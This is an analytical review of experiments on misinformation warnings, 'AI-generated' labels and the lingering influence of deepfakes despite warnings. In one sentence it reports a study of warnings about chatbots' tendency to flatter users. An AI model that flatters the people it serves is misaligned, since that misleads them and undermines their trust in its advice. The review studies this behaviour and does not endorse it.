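Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested for an implied truth effect in May 2017 and did not detect one. They recruited 2,994 Americans, and those assigned to see headlines saw three true and six false ones. In the groups with tags, four of the six false headlines were marked "Disputed" or "Rated false". Belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points in the "Disputed" group and 0.04 in the "Rated false" group, on a scale from 1 to 4. These estimates are close to the effect that Pennycook and colleagues found, which is about 0.03 points on the same scale. But the confidence intervals in this smaller experiment ran from −0.07 to 0.11 for "Disputed" and from −0.05 to 0.16 for "Rated false". The experiment could not reliably detect an effect of this size, so its result is only weak evidence against one.

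The same experiment showed how marks might push belief the other way. Some participants first read a general message about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had shown its users. When no headlines were tagged, this message lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points and in false ones by 0.08. People who saw both the message and "Rated false" tags did not believe true headlines any less. Perhaps the tags directed their suspicion towards the tagged headlines, though the evidence for this is a single statistical interaction.

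General suspicion may explain a null result for AI labels. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, tested whether seeing labelled synthetic images made people more likely to think that later, unlabelled images were made by humans. The total effect was close to zero. According to their analysis, the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and these two effects roughly cancelled out. Random assignment supports the near-zero total more directly than the split into two effects, because separating them usually takes further assumptions.

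Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines, and they suspect that pictures and text affect people differently. Overall, the evidence for some spillover is fairly good, both for warnings on headlines and for labels on images. The size of the spillover in any particular feed is much harder to predict, because it depends on whether the marks lead people to trust the unmarked items or to doubt them.

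### How many false items need a warning?

A small spillover could outweigh a larger warning effect if it acted on many more items. Let m be the share of false items that carry a warning. On the figures from the 2017 experiment, introducing warnings changes average belief in false items by:

0.0112(1 − m) − 0.0324m

The average change in belief in false items is zero when the share carrying warnings, m, is 0.0112 / (0.0112 + 0.0324), or about 26%. Below that share, average belief in false items goes up. The ratio of the two effects is about one-third, which Pennycook and colleagues give as the threshold, but a ratio of one-third gives a break-even share of one-quarter. Their 2019 figures for sharing false headlines do give a threshold near one-third (32%).

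The estimate is rough. With the warning effect held fixed, the break-even share ranges from 13% to 35% across the spillover's confidence interval. For AI labels, the German results imply a break-even share of 17% if the overall spillover applies to unlabelled fakes. The share falls to 11% with the separate spillover estimate for AI images, and if that spillover is actually zero, there is no threshold.

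Belief in true items also matters. If unmarked true items gain the same 0.0112, and no true item gets a warning by mistake, discernment rises by 0.0436m for any m above zero. Below the threshold, warnings would make people believe false items slightly more on average, and would increase belief in true items by more. Whether that is a success depends on the platform's purpose. A health agency that wants fewer people to believe in a fake cure would call it a failure, while someone who wants readers to rank stories correctly might not.

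A bigger weakness is that the calculation holds the spillover at 0.0112 however few items carry warnings. That figure comes from an experiment in which half of the false headlines carried them. For a reader who knows the coverage, the model predicts a much smaller spillover when coverage is low. In the earlier table, belief in an unmarked item rises by 0.13 at 50% coverage and by only 0.02 at 10%. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

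Suppose instead that the spillover shrinks in proportion to the share of false items marked. At m = 0.1, the spillover would be 0.0022, and warnings would lower average belief in false items by about 0.001, rather than raise it by about 0.007 as they would with a constant spillover. There would be no break-even point, because warnings would lower average belief at every level of m. The danger of low coverage therefore depends on whether people notice that coverage is low.

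None of these experiments tested that directly. Pennycook and colleagues marked 50% of the false headlines in 2017 and 75% in 2019, Clayton and colleagues marked 67%, and Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled 50% of the AI images. The 21 experiments that Martel and Rand pooled put warnings on a "high proportion" of the false posts. Comparing the 2017 and 2019 experiments doesn't help much, because so much else changed between them.

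Some evidence hints that people judge coverage badly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants whether some AI images had lacked labels. Of those who had seen labels with mistakes, 72% thought so, as did 67.3% of those who had seen every AI image correctly labelled. The question was leading, as the researchers point out, but the answers hardly changed with the actual coverage. These participants were too pessimistic about coverage, which should limit the spillover. In the 2017 headline experiment, the fifth of participants who took a missing tag as proof of a check were too optimistic. If people's guesses about coverage don't depend on actual coverage, a constant spillover is more realistic than a proportional one, whatever its size.

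An experiment could settle this by marking 5% of false items for one group and 50% for another, then asking both groups to estimate the coverage. Researchers could also tell some participants the true figure. The model predicts that a notice such as "we have checked 3% of posts" would remove most of the spillover without anyone having to mark true items, but this has not been tested.

The share of false items that carry a warning also changes with time. According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook needed more than three days to apply a "Disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated unmarked among others that already had tags. The calculation should therefore use the share of false items that carry a warning when people read them, which may be far lower than the share that eventually get one.

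## Do "AI-generated" labels change what people believe?

An "AI-generated" label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. Readers have to decide what the label implies, and many treat it as partly a judgment of whether the claim is true.

Believing an item less because it is labelled "AI-generated" can be reasonable. Imagine a feed of 1,000 items, 100 of them made with AI. Forty of those 100 are false, and so are 90 of the other 900. A reader who knows nothing about an item's origin should give it an 87% chance of being true, and a reader who learns that AI made it should lower that to 60%. If AI-made items were false as often as the rest, the label should not change the reader's estimate. These numbers are invented, and Full Fact's counts are too unrepresentative to replace them, so it is hard to say how far a label should lower belief.

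Whether AI made an item matters more directly when the item is itself the evidence. The picture of Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag is a reason to think he held one only if it is a real photograph. An argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on its author in the same way, because readers can weigh the reasons for themselves. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between experiments on AI labels.

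### Pictures of events that never happened

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Process labels, which include AI-origin labels, describe how the content was made. Harm labels are veracity warnings that the content may mislead. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-made and misleading. Some participants saw a label in a small banner under the picture, and others saw no label. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

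In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 (0.16 to 0.37) and a "False" label by 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33). The confidence interval for the difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" only just excluded zero, and the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

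The label "Manipulated" describes a process but also suggests a motive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a survey by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead.

The second experiment, with 4,356 people, tested the effects of mentioning AI and warning of harm separately. A label could state that AI had generated the picture, state that someone had edited or digitally altered it, or leave out how it was made. It could also warn that the picture "could mislead people". On average, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations and the warning lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered it by 0.34. These estimates imply that "AI-Generated" alone lowered belief by about 0.23 and "Misleading" alone by about 0.21. So labels about origin and labels about harm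 had roughly the same effect, and neither strengthened the other's effect when they were combined.

In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the "Misleading" label lowered belief by 0.28 standard deviations and the "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.27. But their "Misleading" label also mentioned AI. Wittenberg and colleagues tested a version that didn't, so their study is better evidence that calling content misleading and calling it AI-generated have similar effects on belief.

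People also reported that the "AI-Generated" label helped them judge whether content was true. In the second American experiment, participants rated it 0.21 standard deviations more helpful for this than "Misleading", even though only "Misleading" is about whether content is true or false. Participants in the first experiment, however, rated "AI-Generated" as less helpful for this than each of the other three labels. People commonly seem to treat the AI label as a judgment about truth, but how strongly they do so depends on which other labels researchers compare it with.

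The plain "AI-Generated" label did not, however, detectably change people's willingness to share the post in either experiment (falls of 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, with intervals that include both zero and a modest fall). In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that reputation may matter, as it may with fact-check warnings, because sharing an AI picture carries less shame, particularly if it is funny.

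Every picture in the American experiments was misleading, so they can't show what the same labels do to harmless illustrations and true stories.

### True headlines lose credibility too

In the first experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), run in August and September 2023, about 2,000 Americans saw eight true headlines and eight false ones. ChatGPT had rewritten four of each. Some participants saw AI labels, others saw "False" labels on the false headlines, and a control group saw no labels.

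AI labels lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for "False" labels, so people clearly didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and about as much for headlines written by a person as for those written by ChatGPT. It made people more suspicious of headlines in general, without changing how well they told true headlines from false ones. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so the quality of the writing doesn't explain the suspicion.

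The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain in March 2024, looked for the reason. Some participants saw the labels without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated":

- A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved the style.
- A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

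Labels with no definition lowered ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale, and labels with the third definition lowered them by 0.08. Labels with either of the first two definitions had no detectable effect. People who got no definition reacted as if AI had done all the work. When the researchers asked such people what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7), but they doubted that it had picked the topic (3.29).

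Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* also reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than messages labelled "AI-assisted". A meta-analysis published online as *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS* pooled 440 comparisons of how people respond to AI and human labels in areas such as finance, health care and entertainment. People responded less favourably to the AI label by 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy. When its autonomy was limited, the difference was 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero.

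Creative writing may be an exception. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or had helped a person write it. But these ratings measured how good people thought the writing was, not whether it changed their beliefs about the world.

If people assume that an unexplained label means full automation, they will judge a news outlet that uses AI to tidy its prose more harshly than it deserves. The EU's exemption for text under human editorial control avoids some of this problem, because the text that must carry a label is more likely to be fully automated. Outlets that label everything as a precaution would lose that advantage.

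### Less accurate, but no less persuasive

Readers can doubt an article's accuracy and still be persuaded by it. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested whether an AI label changes how accurate an article seems and how much it persuades (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Their 3,861 participants came from a random sample of British addresses, so they resemble the population far better than the volunteers in most of these studies. All of them read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

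The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. Judging by the precision of the estimates, that is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, close to the smaller of the effects found for pictures. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Neither support for the policy (a fall of 0.022 points on a five-point scale, p = 0.616) nor general concern about misinformation changed much.

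The accuracy penalty was smaller among a random half of the sample who first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in newsrooms. The estimates imply a penalty of about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. They think it made AI seem more normal, so the label was less surprising.

The result for policy support is weaker than it looks, because participants gave their opinion only once, after reading, and every group read an article. Comparing labelled and unlabelled articles therefore can't show whether the article persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, there was no persuasion for a label to undo.

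Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* by asking for opinions before and after participants read a message. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as importing prescription drugs. GPT-4o wrote the messages and the researchers corrected only factual errors, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

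The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but this should affect all three groups alike. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. Yet opinion moved by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

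The comparison with the human expert is slightly less conclusive. Opinion moved 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human-expert label (−2.89 to 0.80). Among participants who believed the label they saw, the difference was 1.82 points and close to statistical significance. But excluding those who didn't believe it partly undermines the random assignment, because people who reject an AI label may differ from people who reject a human one. Older participants responded less to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human.

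This experiment differs from a tag on a social media post in ways that make a null result more likely. Its label described an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is closer to a recommendation than a plain "AI-generated" tag. Few Americans have fixed views on the topics it used, which left room for opinions to move. On abortion or immigration, a label might give people an excuse to dismiss an argument they already disliked, though that is a guess. And even without a label, 31% of the unlabelled group thought that AI had written their message.

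A more recent experiment also found that a label changed how people judged an item without directly changing its influence on them. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people, recruited through the Chinese survey platform Credamo, a five-minute AI-made video about the Pomodoro method, a way of working in timed intervals. A label in the corner of the screen made the video seem less authentic, but had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk, or willingness to share the video or follow its advice. This reaction is sensible, because the quality of time-management advice doesn't depend on how the video was made.

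### A label that made false posts more credible

The most worrying result comes from Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. In spring 2024 they asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo, on subjects such as heart health and carcinogens in food. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red line at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

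The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones. The regression coefficients imply a rise of about 0.7 points. If that held in general, AI labels on health advice would be harmful.

Lin and Zhang propose that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, and as cold, which makes a careful explanation less believable. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. They didn't test either idea directly. Attitudes to AI explained only part of the pattern. Hostility to AI weakened the label's boost to false posts on one of the two topics but made no detectable difference on the other.

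A more mundane possibility is that seeing "Attention" in red makes people less sure of their first judgement, whichever way it went. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and the label moved both kinds towards the middle of the scale. If people were only becoming less sure, that would still be bad for discernment, but it wouldn't mean that anyone found the rumours more convincing because a machine wrote them. The label would also have little effect on belief in a falsehood that people already half believe.

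The size of the result is another reason for caution. The rise of 0.7 points is more than three times the drop for the accurate posts, and far larger than any effect of an AI label in the bigger experiments. There were only four false posts, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the rise. Lin and Zhang checked whether some posts were more credible than others overall, but not whether the label's effect varied from post to post. Altay and Gilardi, with more than ten times as many participants and more headlines, found that the label lowered belief in true and false items alike. The Chinese result is worth retesting with fifty posts, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI labels make rumours more believable.

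### Why do the experiments disagree?

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Participants | What carried the label | Judgement of the item | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579, US, late 2023 | Pictures of false events | Belief fell | No detectable change in sharing |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877, Germany, April 2025 | AI-made news pictures | Belief fell | n/a |
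| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976, US and UK, 2023–24 | True and false headlines | Accuracy fell slightly | No change in trust in news |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861, UK, mid-2024 | Policy article | Accuracy fell | No change in policy support |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601, US, 2024 | Policy arguments | No change in accuracy | No change in persuasion |
| Fu and colleagues | 617, Chinese platform | Instructional video | Authenticity fell | No direct change in trust or sharing |
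| Lin and Zhang | 433, China, spring 2024 | True and false health posts | Fell for true, rose for false | n/a |

Reviews of the research also find mixed results. A 2026 review of countermeasures to misinformation, publicised by the Social Science Research Council, concluded that content labels modestly reduce perceived credibility on average, but that the effect varies widely by medium, design and context. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, examined 47 studies of AI in journalism. Only ten tested explicit disclosure, and most of those found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when the disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight. The review didn't pool the studies' results, so the findings of no effect could mean either that there was none or that the individual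 studies were too small to detect a small one.

The difference between images and text can't fully explain when labels work. Labels have some of their largest effects on pictures, but Wang and colleagues found a comparable drop in perceived accuracy for an article that was mostly text, and labels also made headlines less credible.

The difference between reporting an event and making an argument fits the results better. Labels made people less likely to believe that something had happened when the only evidence was a picture, but didn't weaken the persuasive effect of arguments that readers could assess for themselves. Headlines fall in between, since readers have to trust them about what happened but don't treat them as recordings. No experiment here directly varied whether the content reported an event or made an argument. A fair test would hold the medium constant, for example by putting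 the same label on an eyewitness account and an opinion piece, both in plain text. If this explanation is right, the label should reduce belief in the eyewitness account much more than it reduces the persuasiveness of the opinion piece.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues found lower perceived accuracy but unchanged policy support in the same people, so differences in sample or date can't explain the gap. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar pattern with chatbots in an experiment with 2,610 people. Warnings about a chatbot's tendency to flatter lowered people's trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A basic notice that they were dealing with AI didn't change their perceptions. However, Gallegos and colleagues found no drop in perceived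 accuracy either, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain their result, though the word "expert" might help explain it.

Some labels could also fail because people don't take in the information. Nearly all participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study believed the label, but Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) did find this problem when they showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Afterwards, people remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. The labels did little to correct these mistakes. Those who believed they had seen an AI image rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. People's beliefs about the picture weren't randomly assigned, so those who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect the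 picture was AI-generated.

AI labels may also have more effect when people can compare AI content with human content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Altay and Gilardi likewise note that in a study by Longoni and colleagues, an AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message, so participants had nothing to compare it with. But Wittenberg and colleagues also showed each person a single post and found clear effects, so a comparison isn't necessary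 when the item is a picture of an event.

Reliance on volunteers explains less of the disagreement among earlier findings than Wang and colleagues suggest. Studies of volunteers found both the clearest falls in belief and the clearest null result, and two of those studies recruited Americans within about a year of each other.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI labels lose their effect over time. In the pooled consumer research, the penalty for an AI label shrank from 0.42 standard deviations in 2015–2019 to 0.12 in work from 2020 onwards, and it vanished for judgements, though not for feelings and behaviour. Wang and colleagues' result with a short explanation also suggests that familiarity weakens the label's effect. But for pictures, the effect found in Germany in 2025 was at least as large as those found in the United States in 2023. Familiarity may make people more comfortable with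 AI writing while teaching them, correctly, that a synthetic picture is not proof of anything. None of these experiments tested Europeans after the EU's disclosure duty began to apply in August 2026, so any estimate of how labels affect people who see them every day is still an extrapolation.

### The person who discloses

Most of these studies measured how a label changes people's view of the content, but it can also change their view of whoever posted it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also describes a study in which Li and Lu found that people reacted better to a generated news image when the organisation said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it cited cost. Even with the privacy explanation,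 people trusted the organisation less than they would have if it had used a photograph.

Because labels can reduce trust, any scheme that relies on people to declare their own AI use gives them a reason not to. A charity that labels its AI-generated illustrations loses some trust, which a fraudster can avoid by saying nothing, unless a detector catches him.

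## Can content influence people who know it is fake?

A person can notice a label, understand it and believe it, and the content may still affect their judgement. Psychologists call this continued influence. They studied it in written stories long before deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of people doing or saying things they never did.

In a classic experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a news report that first attributed a warehouse fire to carelessly stored flammable materials and later withdrew that explanation. Participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the explanation when they answered questions about the fire, according to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*.

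*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual way to measure this effect. Some participants read the claim and its correction, some read only the claim, and a baseline group never reads the claim. A correction typically moves answers towards those of the baseline group, but often not all the way. The remaining difference is the continued influence.

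Much of this research measures what people think after reading a correction, whether or not they believe the correction. Participants who distrust it will also keep using the original claim, because they still believe that claim. To show that content influences people who know it is fake, researchers also have to find out which participants accept that it is fake.

### Why a correction may not undo a claim

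Memory researchers have two main explanations for why corrected claims continue to influence people, and both could be true. One is retrieval failure, in which people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. This can't fully explain the effect because, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes, it also occurs in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

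The other explanation is incomplete updating. People build a mental model of an event, and a claim about its cause can be central to that model. Removing the claim leaves a gap, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that an alternative explanation, such as arson in the warehouse, can fill the gap and remove the effect.

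Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, compared the two explanations experimentally. Their 435 participants read about a water department that shut down after fish died. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company and another withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with low credibility. Some participants learned each source's credibility just before reading its statement, and others learned it afterwards but before giving their final judgements.

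When participants knew in advance how credible the sources were, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence of the accusation and a credible retractor weakened it. When they found out afterwards, neither source's credibility made a detectable difference. If continued influence depended only on what people retrieve when they make a judgement, the late information should have had an effect too. The result favours the updating explanation, at least over the short term, since the experiment took about an hour and gave participants little time to forget the retraction.

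This is a reason to warn viewers before a video instead of after it, so that they have the warning in mind while they interpret what they see.

### A confession to taking a bribe

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings of this kind in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, participants watched a 60-second video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local government official named John Carter admitted taking a bribe.

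The researchers made three versions of a video. An actor played Carter in the real video, and software replaced his face with another actor's in the deepfake. The control was the real video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, so viewers saw the same man in the same bar but heard nothing that showed whether he had committed a crime. Earlier studies of deepfake warnings had no such baseline.

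Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The researchers labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

The first experiment, in November 2022, had 175 American participants. The 100 who saw the control video gave an average guilt rating of −0.40. The other 75 saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and gave an average rating of 0.87. The difference is 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.28). The warned participants also rated Carter 1.02 standard deviations less suitable for public office than the control group did.

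The second experiment, in April 2023, randomly assigned 275 Americans to seven groups. It added a generic warning that deepfakes exist, with no mention of the video participants were about to watch.

| Video | Warning | Mean guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty and cited the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, words masked | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% |
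| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific | 1.29 | 65.8% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control video. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, a little over 60% less. The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, even though it didn't make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also weakened the effect of the real confession.

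The third experiment, in September 2024, used a different story and newer technology. In it, 223 people in the UK watched a two-minute video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Those who saw an AI-generated version after the specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 1.56 for those who saw the real video with the same warning and 2.00 for those who saw the real video without a warning. Warned viewers still leaned towards believing the confession, but the experiment had no masked version, so it doesn't show how they would have answered without hearing it.

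The most striking results come from participants who saw a warning and the deepfake, and then said they thought the video was fake.

| Experiment | Number who accepted that the deepfake was fake | Their mean guilt rating | Judged the person guilty and cited the video | Comparison group's mean guilt rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.87 | 53.8% | −0.40 (masked video) |
| 2 | 47 | 0.43 | 44.7% | −0.29 (masked video) |
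| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 2.00 (real video, no warning) |

In the second experiment, the difference from the control group was 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.85). The confession seems to have influenced even people who accepted that the video was fake, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Did they really know it was fake?

The researchers appear to have counted participants as having "accepted" that the video was fake if they answered "maybe yes" or higher when asked whether it was a deepfake. Some of them may have been only fairly sure, which would give them good reason to put some weight on the confession. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the video is fake. If it is fake, she puts the chance of Carter's guilt at 40%, and if it is real, at 95%. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 57%, so she should lean towards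 "guilty". If she were 95% sure that the video was fake, her estimate should be about 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why ordinary uncertainty can look like continued influence. A stricter test would include only participants who answered "definitely yes", but these experiments were probably too small for that.

Clark and Lewandowsky also say they cannot rule out that participants treated the video as a clue from the storyteller. Carter is a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, and the video is nearly all that participants know about him. They may have judged him the way filmgoers judge a character guilty of a murder while knowing that nobody died. Participants' written explanations showed no confusion about the set-up, but this is only mildly reassuring, because someone who took the video as a clue might simply write "he admitted it".

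The guilt ratings in the first experiment fit this worry. The average was 0.87 both for the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake and for the whole group of 75, so the other 23 must also have averaged about 0.87. If participants were using the video as evidence, those who thought it might be genuine should have been surer of Carter's guilt. With only 23 people, the lack of a difference could be chance, but it may also mean that many participants didn't see the video's authenticity as relevant to the question.

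The exclusions could also have exaggerated the effect. Participants who heard Carter's confession had to remember where he said the money was to stay in the analysis. Someone who took the warning seriously and stopped listening would probably have failed. The researchers dropped 29 people from the first experiment for failing an attention check and ended up with 75 warned participants and 100 in the control group. If most of the 29 came from the warned group, the analysis lost some of the people on whom the warning had worked best.

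The experiments are good evidence that a deepfake still has some effect on people who have been warned about it, but weaker evidence that people are swayed by a recording they are certain is worthless as proof.

### A false witness

Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash, which included a comment from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, about the state of the roads. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. A control group read only the briefing.

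The warning was stronger than those in the earlier experiments. It read that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false", and it stayed on the screen for at least five seconds. In the first experiment, the warning lowered perceived guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations, judging by the paper's test statistics. Warned participants still considered Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did.

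Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when the witness seems less credible. In the first experiment, they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the Indian accent less. But participants found the Indian-accented witness slightly more convincing, perhaps because they could more easily hear flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent. The warning was about equally effective with both accents.

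In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with past fraud convictions. The two descriptions also gave her different names, which could have affected the result. Discrediting the witness lowered perceived guilt by about 0.68 standard deviations on average, at least as much as the warning did, but it didn't make the warning more effective. The warning lowered perceived guilt by roughly 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor and by only 0.27 when she was introduced as a fraudster, perhaps because people had already discounted much of what the fraudster said.

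Together, the warning and the attack on the witness removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Judging by the test statistics, participants who received both still rated Whittaker's guilt about one standard deviation higher than the control group did.

The samples are large enough to establish that some influence remained, but the results don't explain why. The main analyses included everyone who saw the warning, whether or not they accepted it, and the wording "likely to be false" leaves room for the accusation to be true. The control group heard no accusation against Whittaker, so some of the remaining suspicion may come simply from linking his name to the crime, which a newspaper story exposing the fake would also do. Adding a group that only read about a fake accusation would show how much the video itself adds.

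Even if discrediting the witness had strengthened the warning, it would be a poor policy, because the person shown in a deepfake is often a victim too. Spearing and colleagues point out that attacking that person's character could harm someone who never said the words.

### Combining a warning with a correction

A warning about where content came from gives people a reason to doubt it but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving people both a warning and an explanation works better. Across two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a misleading one written with ChatGPT. The misleading article was in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants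 then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory.

In the first experiment, two warnings had no detectable effect on how much the article influenced people. One was ChatGPT's own disclaimer ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."). The other was a longer passage, shown before the article, explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. The longer passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information generally, but the article still persuaded them. Gallegos and colleagues found a similar result with labels on policy arguments.

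The second experiment used an article with invented experts and statistics. Some participants read an expanded passage about AI's faults beforehand, some read a correction afterwards, and some read both. The correction said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. The table shows how much each measure reduced agreement with the theory among people who read the misleading article. The figure for the combination was converted from the paper's test statistics.

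| Measure | Reduction in agreement, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about AI before the article | 0.25 | No |
| Correction after the article | 0.36 | Yes |
| Both | about 0.65 | Yes |

Only the combination of the two measures left no detectable influence. Participants who received both still agreed with the theory about 0.2 standard deviations more than those who read the neutral article, a gap that could be chance or a small lasting effect. The article's full effect was about 0.85 standard deviations, so the combination removed roughly three-quarters of it. That is close to the sum of the two measures' separate effects, so there is no need to assume that each made the other stronger.

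The correction also told participants that critics say the theory mainly benefits the wealthy, which is a new argument against it. Some people may have ended up near the baseline because this argument offset the misleading article's remaining influence.

Other kinds of advance warning may work better than a general account of AI's faults. Researchers call such warnings "inoculation", and they more often teach people to recognise misleading techniques than to distrust a source. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation can reduce the continued influence of misinformation.

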